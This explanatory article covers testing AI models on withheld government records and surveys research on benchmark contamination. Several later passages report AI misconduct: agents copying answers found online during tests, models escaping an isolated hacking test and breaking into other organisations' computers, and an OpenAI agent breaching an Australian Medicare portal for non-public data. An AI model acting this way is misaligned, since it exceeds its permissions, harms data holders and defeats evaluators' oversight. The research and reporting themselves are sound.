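# Testing AI models on restricted government records kept out of training data

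## What would it mean to test AI models on records the government has kept back?

Governments hold health, tax and court records that they have never published. Testing AI models on these records is a proposed remedy for a known weakness of AI testing, which is that a model's training data may already include the test questions and their answers. Under the proposal, a public body would set some of its records aside, keep them from developers, run models on them itself and publish only the scores. The idea draws on machine learning, statistics, computer security and data protection law. It mainly concerns language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

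### Training, testing and contamination

To train a language model, a developer gathers a huge collection of web pages, books, computer code and other documents, called the training corpus, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the model predicts that text well. The corpus contains nothing written after a certain date, the training cutoff. Outsiders rarely learn what a corpus contains. *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (Majithia and Simperl, 2024) calls the contents "closely guarded secrets".

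To find out what a model can do, testers give it a set of questions, called the test set, and compare its answers with an answer key. A benchmark is a test set that many developers share, with agreed rules for scoring. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) say benchmarks are popular because they are convenient, so anyone can repeat the test on any model and compare the results. They also say that benchmarks miss things, such as how people use a system after it is deployed, and that test data can leak into training.

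This kind of leakage is called contamination. It occurs when test items, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data or in sources it can look up during the test. It can happen without cheating, because many benchmarks are on the open web, where developers collect training text. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe an early case in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none out of ten recent ones. The model had probably encountered the older problems in training and was partly recalling them.

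A tester who suspects that a model was trained on the test material often can't prove it. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of speech recognition in West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands, notes one reason: commercial systems have safeguards against reciting their training data word for word, so a model may have memorised a passage and still not reproduce it on request. The researchers therefore built a new test from unpublished text. Keeping back government records would do the same on a much larger scale.

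How well a tester can guard the questions depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own computers, so the tester never has to send the questions to anyone else. The developer of a closed model, such as Google's Gemini, keeps the parameters secret and offers the model only as a service, so every question goes to the developer's servers. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A student remembers a few questions at most, whereas an AI company can log the whole test each time someone runs it, and the log may end up in later training data.

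### What governments hold, and who may see it

An administrative record is information that a public body collects while running a service. Johnson and Refsum (2025), in *Governing in the Age of AI*, give tax records, welfare payments, school enrolments and the use of health services as examples. They point out that such records cover more or less everyone who uses a service, whereas a survey reaches only a sample of people. *The role of government as a provider of data for AI*, from GPAI, an international partnership on AI policy, adds census information, statutory registers and case law.

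Some government records, such as statutes, are already public, and software can collect them from the web for training data. Once a record is public, a tester can no longer rule out that a model was trained on it, though publication does not guarantee that the model learned its contents. Majithia and Simperl found that UK government websites contribute to language models' knowledge, while the datasets on data.gov.uk, the government's open data portal, do not.

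A restricted-access record is an administrative record that only approved people may see, for approved purposes. Often they must work inside a controlled computer system and cannot take the records out. Restricted records are not necessarily secret. Doctors, clerks, software suppliers and researchers routinely handle them, and a newspaper may have reported the same court case that a closed file describes.

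### The proposal, with three examples

A health service, tax authority or court administration would reserve a sample of its restricted records as a held-back test set (some sources say "sequestered"). No developer or project that trains models would receive these records. When a developer wanted a score, or a government department was considering buying a model, the public body would run the model under its own control, compare the output with the answer key and release the result.

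This reference returns to three examples.

The first is a GP record, a family doctor's file of a patient's diagnoses, test results and medicines over the years. The model's task is to find unsafe prescriptions, such as a drug that is dangerous for someone with failing kidneys. The answer key might come from pharmacists who reviewed the same file.

In the tax example, the model judges whether a return misreports the taxpayer's income, and testers check its answer against the findings of an audit. In a court case, the model makes a forecast. It receives the file as it stood on the day of the decision and estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend within, for instance, two years. Testers then compare the estimate with later convictions, though these are an incomplete measure of reoffending because they include only offences that somebody detected and prosecuted.

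*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) shows roughly what the routine looks like on a small scale. The researchers tested language models on records from a Boston hospital, which have had names removed and are available to approved users under a data use agreement. They ran every model on their own hardware or on a rented server they controlled, and sent no patient text to an outside company. They stored the models' scores for each patient, froze their analysis plan, and then compared the scores with what had happened to the patients. However, the records are not a held-back test set, because other approved users can obtain them and no public body reserves them for testing.

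One reason for a government to test AI models on its own records is that it has to test AI anyway. Ho and colleagues report that US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, and that White House budget office rules require agencies to test high-impact systems under realistic conditions before deployment. Suitable tests are scarce. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* says that no benchmark exists for public-sector work, so each agency runs its own evaluation and cannot compare results with the others. It adds that none of the usual benchmarks checks whether a model can work out a family's eligibility for food assistance when a dependant-care deduction and a state-specific waiver both apply. An agency's past cases contain thousands of problems like that one.

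Outsiders have to take the score from a secret test largely on trust. Truong and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing that a benchmark's content (the questions, the key and the scoring rule) stay secret while its design (what the test is supposed to measure, and the evidence that it does) is published. The SAT works much like this. Its owner guards the live questions but publishes the specifications, along with studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues also think it matters who runs the test. They rate trust in the face recognition tests of NIST, the US standards institute, as high, because a neutral government body runs them on data that it withholds from the vendors. They rate trust in the private leaderboards of the company Scale AI as only moderate. This favours a public body as tester, although the advantage would shrink if the same body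 had already bought the model or was promoting its maker.

### Five conditions

For the scores to mean anything, and for a public body to be entitled to produce them, five conditions must hold.

The model must not have seen the records or close variants of them before the test, and if it has web access, it must not be able to look them up during the test. A famous court case would not qualify, even if the file has never left the courthouse, because details of the case are public.

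The test also needs a valid answer key, meaning one that captures what the score is supposed to measure. Public bodies collect records to treat patients, raise revenue and process cases, not to test models. If auditors missed some hidden income, for example, a model that spots it will be marked wrong.

The test must also avoid leaking either the records or the model. With an open-weight model, only the records need protection. With a closed model, both do, and each side needs information that the other wants to keep private, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the "mutual privacy problem". According to Google DeepMind (2026), testers have usually had to either give the developer their questions, which the developer may then see in advance, or get the model's weights from the developer, which puts the developer's intellectual property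 at risk. If the questions contain people's medical histories, the first option also exposes those histories to the developer.

Scores must remain reliable when the same records are used repeatedly, but every published score gives the developer a little information about those records. In the extreme case, a developer submits the same model twice with one answer changed and learns from the difference in scores whether the new answer was right. Developers seldom do this, but a team that keeps whichever version scored best will slowly fit its model to that set of records without ever seeing one of them. A public body could replace the records more often, but this would mean using more people's files.

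Finally, the use must be lawful, and the public must accept it. People gave this information to get treatment or because the law required it, and few had AI testing in mind. Legal permission alone may not be enough. Johnson and Refsum, who want much wider use of British public data through a planned National Data Library, warn that too little transparency and public engagement damaged earlier data schemes.

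### How far the idea has got

The core of the proposal dates back to at least 2018, when the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a group on AI in health with the World Health Organization. Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel (2018) laid out the group's plan, which centred on a "secret test set", in *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health*. Developers would train models on any data they liked and submit them to a platform. The platform would check that each model was eligible (for example, that it ran within a time and memory limit), run it on secret data under the group's management, return the results and post them on a leaderboard.

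Two features of the plan have become problems. It assumed that developers would hand over their models, which the owners of closed models are reluctant to do. It also returned results to developers so that they could improve their models, and doing this repeatedly makes a test set a less reliable measure. The group meant to find test data separately for each medical problem, rather than ask any government to reserve its own administrative records.

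India has come closest to a government scheme for this kind of testing. In September 2024, its National Health Authority signed an agreement with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Kanpur to build a benchmarking platform (BioSpectrum India, 2024). Developers would be able to validate models on data from outside their own datasets, drawn from the national digital health programme, the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission. *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* (Ang) adds that the institute would build a database protected against statistical dredging, the practice of trying different analyses until one looks good by chance. IIT Kanpur's *UP Digital Health Stack* sets a more ambitious goal, "near zero-knowledge validation" of proprietary models on proprietary data, in which neither side would learn much about what the other holds.

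The health minister launched the platform, BODH, at a summit in New Delhi in early 2026. Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), a government briefing, presents it as a way to test health AI before it is deployed at scale. It resembles the proposal in some ways. Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* mentions "central private test sets". Developers send their algorithms to the data and never see the patient records, according to India Med Today (2026).

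But both outlets also report that developers can train models through the platform, so BODH is more than a reserve for testing. This need not compromise the private test sets if the operators keep them strictly apart from the training records. In May 2026, Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) still described the platform as under development. The winning entries at a January hackathon, covered in Asianet Newsable's *NHA IIT Kanpur hackathon aims for secure federated health AI in India*, dealt with cataracts and diabetic eye disease rather than language models reading patient files. One of the platform's leaders told the Millennium Post that BODH should replace randomised controlled trials as the default way to audit health AI. That seems to claim too much, since a test on stored records cannot show whether patients do better when their doctors use the tool.

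In the United States, the parts of such a test exist separately. NIST opened a general programme for testing models on withheld data in July 2026, but NIST's *AITE FAQ* lists its first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and video events. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes work by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit OpenMined on evaluations in which data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. That agreement is to do research and sets no records aside.

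As of December 2026, no government appears to reserve health, tax or court records systematically for testing language models, and nobody seems to have put forward the whole proposal under its own name. Much of the policy debate favors opening data instead. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* (2026) urges the federal government to open more of its data to AI developers, because they have used up much of what is freely available. USAFacts' *AI-ready data* calls for agencies to produce and publish test sets for language models. Either course could be good policy for a given set of records, but both are hard to undo, because a record that has entered a training corpus can no longer serve as unseen test data.

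## How much does contamination inflate test scores?

Measured inflation ranges from undetectable to most of a model's score. Much of this variation depends on how many copies of a test item appeared in the training data, at what stage of training they appeared, and whether the model could look up the answer during the test. Test items can reach a model by four routes: the web text used in initial training, later and more targeted training, prompts that a provider logs, and pages that the model finds by searching during the test.

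### Test items in pretraining text

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added test items to the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. They took MATH, a public benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of it into ordinary web text, and trained small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on the mixtures. In the test, the models had to write out a solution rather than pick one from a list.

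With up to about 10 copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The gain came from recitation. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell back to the baseline, which was practically zero for models this small. Adding randomness to the models' choice of words also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, presumably because one wrong word can make the rest of a memorised solution go wrong.

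One hundred copies of MATH made up a very large share of the training text in this experiment, about 2% for the largest model and a fifth for the smallest. MATH runs to about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and commercial models train on trillions, so 100 copies would be a much smaller share of their training text. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that extra training on fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and leading commercial models are far larger than any in this experiment. The 100-copy threshold therefore may not apply to them.

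*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines four released base models, which are models that have had no further tuning after pretraining. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from a public benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, produced the next questions in the test set, in order, with the correct answers. In one case it also reproduced a typing error from the original.

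The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question and answer matched. For ERNIE, 96% of the items in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of those in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, counted as leaked. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and under 1%.

They then recalculated every score with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5 points and the other two models lost 1.5 or less. Marking every leaked item wrong exaggerates the effect of recall, because a model could have solved some of those items anyway. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to under 4, which clearly understates its programming ability. However, the exact-match count misses any item that leaked in a reworded form.

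### Fine-tuning and logged prompts

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ran something close to a randomised trial of leaks at this stage. Singh wrote 2,048 new sets of programming tasks in which the right choice among four values depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Two copies of each model then received the facts for opposite halves of the tasks, so for every task one copy had received the answer and the other had not.

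Without the leaked fact, the models answered correctly about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure to it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain (3.2 to 10.3 points), and some of the gain remained even when Singh restructured the data in the task.

This seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models lost all the benefit of contamination when the wording changed. The results probably differ because the models had memorised different things. Reciting a long solution depends on a familiar starting point, but Singh's models had learned a short link between a label and a value, which was just as useful after the rewording. A multiple-choice answer or a diagnosis code looks more like Singh's case. Still, nobody could have solved these tasks without the leak, so the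 experiment doesn't measure how much exposure adds on questions that a model can already partly answer.

Commercial models also show signs of leaks in their later training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list the task's instructions, it listed all four ranges that the hidden scoring program checks. When solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 for its predecessor. Some of these may have been good guesses, since any harmony textbook gives vocal ranges, but guessing would not easily explain so large an increase.

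The same model's score on 89 coding tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Heavy training on similar tasks could cause that drop even if the test itself never leaked.

No public study appears to have measured how much training on logged prompts raises test scores. Outsiders could hardly measure this, because only the provider knows what it logged and whether it trained on the log. A log normally contains the question but not the official answer, which should limit the effect. However, many testers use a second model to grade the answers, and they usually have to send that model the answer key, which may then be logged too.

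### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can copy test answers it finds online, even if they weren't in its training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents (models that look things up over several steps). For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. In one log, an agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

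When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the score on a whole exam by roughly half a point. The true effect is probably larger, because other sites also contain test questions. Restricting the agents to pages from before a benchmark's release also lowered their scores, though some of the excluded pages may have been legitimate sources.

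Medical questions leak more because exam-preparation sites and forums copy them widely. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. It found answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, and got over 95% of those right. In MedQA, another exam set, it found answers for fewer than 3% of the questions. But Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, so the leak rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. Their method assumes that leaked and unleaked questions are equally difficult.

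Agents can also find answers during a test. CAISI, the AI standards centre at NIST, found agents retrieving published walkthroughs of hacking exercises and looking up later versions of software they had to repair. One exercise's configuration file accidentally contained the solution, which agents found without going online. Such successes were rare in CAISI's tests. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, which discusses an observation by Anthropic, raises the possibility that agents may also come across traces that agents in earlier test runs left on the web as they searched.

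### Why outsiders struggle to detect contamination

The simplest check, text overlap, searches the training corpus for strings of words from the test. Outsiders rarely have the corpus, so they search the web instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found contamination rates of 1% to 47% across six benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) took 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. It estimates that removing such questions would lower scores in science and technical subjects by about 5.4 points. Neither method covers a developer's private data or proves that a given model trained on the pages it found.

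Membership inference instead uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns that text an unusually high probability. An early large survey, *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), measured how predictable the text of GSM8K and MATH was to 31 models, and how often they could produce the exact next five or ten tokens. The results raised suspicions about several models, including the Aquila2 series, which were trained on GSM8K data according to their documentation. The two measures did not always agree. A model trained on reworded questions could assign the original text a suspiciously high probability but fail to continue it exactly.

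Translation can hide contamination from both kinds of check. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions and then tested them in English. All four improved as exposure increased. Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen's from 55.3% to 58.1%.

The researchers then tried to detect the exposure with Min-K%++, a likelihood test. On MMLU, it scored between 0.33 and 0.44 at separating seen from unseen texts, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is chance. Another probe, which hides a wrong answer option and asks the model to fill it in, gave a clear signal for one model at high exposure but little for most of the others. On a reading test that supplied the relevant passage, exposure had no consistent effect on scores. The experiment shows that these checks can fail,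 but it doesn't show how often translated leaks occur, because the models were small and the exposure was deliberate.

Closed models are even harder to check for contamination because their training data is secret, they have safeguards against reciting it, and their providers often withhold the word-by-word probabilities that likelihood tests need. Testers can still compare any model's scores on original and rewritten questions. But Singh's results mean that a small gap does not rule out contamination, and a large gap may arise only because the rewritten questions are harder.

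*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT models' success on programming and maths problems was related to when the problems came out and how often they appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is good evidence of contamination across a benchmark, but not of contamination in any single question. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a review of 55 studies concluded that no detection method is reliable across all types of contamination, kinds of access and stages of training.

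### How large is the effect overall?

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, tried to express overestimation as a single number. They borrowed the idea of the one-time pad, a secret key that its users throw away after one message. Every six months their system builds test questions from new research papers, uses them once, then publishes and retires them. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose the missing sentences or pick the passage that comes next. For each subject with both a public and a private test, the calculation is:

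2 × (public score − private score) ÷ (public score + private score)

The final figure averages these results and adds a similar term for benchmarks without a counterpart. A model that scores 60% on a public maths benchmark and 20% on the private one gets 1.0 for that pair. The 14 models in the published comparison got between 0.48 and 1.41.

Contamination can't account for all of that. Putting sentences from an economics paper in order is a different skill from answering economics questions. Some models also scored under 10% on the ordering task, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so they probably failed to answer in the required format.

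It is fairer to compare a public test with a private one that has the same kind of questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a private counterpart to GSM8K on which some popular models' accuracy fell by up to 13%.

Other checks find much less inflation. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed one, on a small model that the carmaker Xpeng built for robots and vehicles. Xpeng, which had full access to its own training data, searched the pretraining text for overlapping five-token sequences and the fine-tuning data for questions with a similar meaning, then had people review unclear matches. After the contaminated questions were removed, scores on eight benchmarks changed by −1.7 to +2.3 points, rising on five of them.

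This fits the finding that a few copies in a huge corpus have little effect. But the search by meaning covered only the fine-tuning data, so it could have missed a translated question in the pretraining text. In the 2023 web search, contamination was associated with higher scores on the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks but made little difference on MMLU.

Contamination matters less for ranking models if it raises all their scores equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares original and paraphrased questions on 47 public models and finds that, with rare exceptions, it does. ERNIE's fall from first to last appears to be one of those exceptions. The comparison will miss any advantage that survives paraphrasing. A department that only wants to know which of two models is better can perhaps tolerate uniform inflation, but a health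 service deciding whether a model is safe enough to check prescriptions can't, because it needs to know how often the model will be wrong.

### What defeats each remedy

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which remedies fail to stop it. In direct contamination, the test item itself is in the training data. In derivative contamination, the item is secret but was built from a public document, as when someone builds a private genetics test from published case reports. Temporal contamination affects forecasts, because a model trained after the outcome became known can reproduce it instead of predicting it. In distributional contamination, the items are new but follow a template that is well represented in the training data. Acquired contamination happens during the test, through a search or a stray file. Keeping the test set private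 rules out only direct contamination.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions, used once | Recall of earlier test items | Familiar templates; answers in published source material |
| Date-limited questions | Recall of facts from before the training cutoff | Web search; newer models with later cutoffs |
| Rewritten items | Word-for-word recitation | Short links between question and answer, which survive rewording |
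| Encrypted or unlearnable releases | Accidental collection of the test from the web | A user who reposts the text; recovery of the text from its encoded form |
| Private test sets | Training on the test items | Public source documents; provider logs; repeated scoring |

Fresh and date-limited questions both need constant replacement. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds its questions from facts that changed after a model's cutoff and compares the results with those for questions about earlier facts. That works only if the tester knows the cutoff, and each new model needs a new set of questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues also point out that a changing test makes it harder to track progress from year to year.

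One careless user can defeat encryption and access controls. Han and colleagues note that anyone with access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face can upload it again publicly, and that the copy of Humanity's Last Exam their agents found came from a third party.

Al-Lawati and colleagues therefore propose never releasing the text of the questions. When a language model processes a question, it calculates intermediate numbers that it can use to produce an answer. The benchmark's owner would publish those numbers with the correct answers, so developers could test a model without having the text to train on. Since each model calculates different numbers, somebody would have to translate them for every new model. The proposal also depends on nobody turning the numbers back into text. One obvious attack is to add an instruction to repeat the question, which a model might well follow. That risk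 alone should rule out a public release of numbers calculated from medical histories.

The usual defence against acquired contamination is to cut the model off from the internet, but this can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated system and broke into other organisations' computers. The operator had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key through that break-in.

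Few developers report enough for readers to judge these risks. Angulo and colleagues had two people assess 41 documents, including developers' releases and evaluation papers, and found none that addressed all five types. The assessors often disagreed about details, so the finding is rough.

### What held-back records would add

Most private benchmarks rely partly on published material. A test made from unpublished GP records would not, so it could prevent derivative as well as direct contamination, provided that the records are absent from training data. Restricted records would also help in testing forecasts, because the training data of a model trained last month may include the outcome of a famous trial but is unlikely to include whether an ordinary defendant reoffended. Public services produce new records every day, so a public body could replace its test items without writing new ones.

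Even restricted records would contain patterns familiar to the model, because doctors use stock phrases and many prescribing errors are textbook examples. Whether that counts as contamination depends on what the score should measure. If a health service wants to know how a model will perform on its own patients, common cases belong in the test, since familiarity with them is part of the skill. To find out whether the model can reason about unusual drug combinations, the service needs to score those cases separately.

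The files could also give away answers. A GP record may include a later letter from a pharmacist pointing out the dangerous prescription, and a court file may mention the defendant's next arrest. The tester would have to cut each file off at the right date and check what remains, much as CAISI had to look for solutions in its own test environment. The records also stop being secret once a closed model's developer can log the prompts, unless the test runs in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer that hides the records from both sides' staff.

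Testers could use held-back records to measure contamination as well as avoid it. A court service could score a model on published and unpublished judgments from the same years, using the same questions and scoring rules. The two sets would match more closely than sentence puzzles and public exams do. But courts tend to publish their more important cases, so the court service would have to compare cases of similar length and difficulty before attributing a gap in scores to training data.

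## Are restricted records really absent from training data?

Most restricted records are probably absent from training data, but no public body can prove this for all of its files, so calling them "contamination-free" is an overstatement. Even when a file stays closed, the facts in it can circulate elsewhere, and how often that happens depends on the kind of record.

### Health, tax and court records

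| Record | Usually public | Usually restricted | Where restricted facts may also appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP record | Health statistics; prescribing totals | A patient's diagnoses, test results, letters and medicines | Case reports, patients' forum posts, inquests, research copies |
| Tax return | Company accounts; rulings in tax disputes | The return and any audit of it | Company registers, tribunal rulings, news reports, leaks |
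| Court file | Higher courts' judgments; open hearings | Witness statements, probation reports, most youth and family cases | News reports, online court dockets, background-check sites, research datasets |

Countries draw these lines differently. Norway and Finland, for example, make basic figures on each person's income and tax public.

The tax returns of ordinary employees and sole traders are probably the safest choice, because few people outside the tax authority handle them and nobody writes about them. A company director's return is riskier, since it overlaps with the accounts the company files publicly. If a taxpayer challenged an audit before a tribunal, the published ruling may contain the answer the model is supposed to find. Testers could leave out such cases.

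Few patients have their medical history on the web, but health records travel further than tax returns because more organisations hold copies.

Court files are the hardest records to call absent from training data, because most court hearings are public. Sometimes the outcome a model is meant to forecast is public too. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published data on thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, including whether prosecutors charged them with a new offence within two years. That is nearly the same outcome as the one forecast in the court example, and any model trained since then may have learned from the data.

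To check whether a record's contents are also online, testers could type a patient's or defendant's name into a search engine, but that would reveal information about that person. Searching a downloaded web archive inside a secure system would avoid this problem, but would miss anything not in the archive.

### What models remember from public records

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of medical trials, is a good example of what happens when records are open. It describes trials rather than people, but its records resemble administrative ones because they have standard fields and a dated outcome. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models to forecast whether 675 phase 3 (late-stage) cancer trials would finish or stop early.

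To test whether the models had memorised the trials, Fezzi used a recognition probe that gave each model a trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment figure, and asked it to identify the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. Nobody can work out this number from a trial's design, so the models must have memorised it. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was no use, because every model answered yes for at least 89% of them.

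The models also recalled outcomes, and their definite answers matched the register 72% to 87% of the time. But three-quarters of the trials finished, so a model could score 75% by always answering "completed". A better measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen finished trial gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecaster gets 1. Forecasts based only on the outcomes the models reported recalling had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.82.

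Fezzi then removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered (a prompt ablation). Claude scored 0.887 when given only a trial's number and title and invited to use its memory. It scored 0.899 with the design fields but no enrolment figure. None of the models lost more than 0.016. Some of this performance is ordinary medical knowledge, because a title often names the drug and the disease, and the models scored between 0.73 and 0.87 with those two facts alone.

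A common safeguard against recall is to check whether a model does equally well on the newest records. Fezzi did this by grouping the trials by when their results were posted. The control was a simple statistical model that could not have memorised anything. The language models seemed to pass. The control's score fell furthest in the newest group, from 0.789 to 0.550, possibly because those trials were harder to predict.

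The check failed because it used the date results were posted rather than the date the trial was completed. Results typically appear on the register a year after completion, so a recent posting can describe an old outcome. All 675 trials had reached their main completion date before Claude's training cutoff, and Claude could still identify 66% of the newest group.

The control was also misleading. When a trial ends, the register replaces planned enrolment with the number of patients who actually joined, which is usually low if the trial stopped early (a median of 96, against 296 for finished trials). The control relied heavily on this difference. In the newest group, the stopped trials happened to be large, so low enrolment no longer identified them. Administrative records carry the same risk wherever officials overwrite a field after the outcome, as when a tax authority corrects a return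 after an audit.

The four models scored only 0.57 to 0.72 on 136 trials that the register first listed as finished or stopped after GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. Claude's score fell from 0.899 to 0.722. Part of the drop may be due to a harder mix of trials. Memory doesn't seem to explain why Claude beat GPT-5.5. Claude led by just 0.01 on trials that ended between the two models' cutoffs, which only Claude could have seen. It led by 0.24 on the 43 trials too recent for either model, though this result is shaky because only nine of them had stopped.

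Models do not retain everything that governments publish. In 2024, Majithia and Simperl of the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested this on five small models that are now long out of date. They used "unlearning", roughly training in reverse, to make the models forget around 20 government web pages on welfare benefits. Errors in their answers about benefits rose by 43% on average, and rose least on questions that many other websites also answered. Closing a record likewise keeps little from a model if the facts are available elsewhere.

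They also prompted models for figures from five datasets on data.gov.uk and got the right number in 5 of 195 tests. This is weak evidence that the data were missing from training, because two of the three model families also failed to recall the Bank of England's interest rate, which is widely published online. A model that can't recall such a well-known number could also fail to recall an obscure one that was in its training data.

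### How restricted records escape

Restricted records can leak through intruders, which now include AI agents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got the Medicare server to follow its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data.

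There is no evidence that the agent took patients' records. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It said a review had found no sign of access to patient-level records or personal information. The government also said no personal information was accessed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and the portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The prime minister later called the direct implications minor. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported in November that the government had not released its full review.

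OpenAI said the breach happened while it was training an internal model, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). This matters for contamination because developers train agents partly on the agents' own runs, so anything an agent retrieves during training could influence the model without appearing on the web.

Staff can also leak records by accident. In March 2025, a temporary worker at a government agency in New South Wales uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* reports that it contained personal details of 2,031 people in a home recovery programme, including some health information. The agency has found no evidence that the data are publicly available, and a state cybersecurity team is monitoring the internet and the dark web for them. Whether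 a provider uses an upload for training depends on the account's settings and the provider's policy, and this monitoring can't detect it.

Restricted records can also reach training data more slowly, through copies held by researchers. For example, approved researchers can obtain MIMIC-IV, a collection of patient records from a Boston hospital. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) combined it with records from two Chicago-area health systems, about 122,000 hospital stays in all, and used 70% of each collection for training. This is legitimate research, but some models have now learned from these restricted records. As more researchers hold copies, it becomes harder for a hospital to know which models were trained on its records.

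Governments may also train models on their own records. The largest known example is Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's next medical events much as a chatbot predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers trained it on data from about 57 million people in England, covering more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The data came from hospital admissions, vaccinations and other records, with names and other direct identifiers removed.

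NHS England paused the project in 2025 after the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known about this use of GP data collected for Covid-19 research (Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*). The project still appears to be on hold. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, describes it as paused and not yet submitted for approval, and says no checked results have left the secure system.

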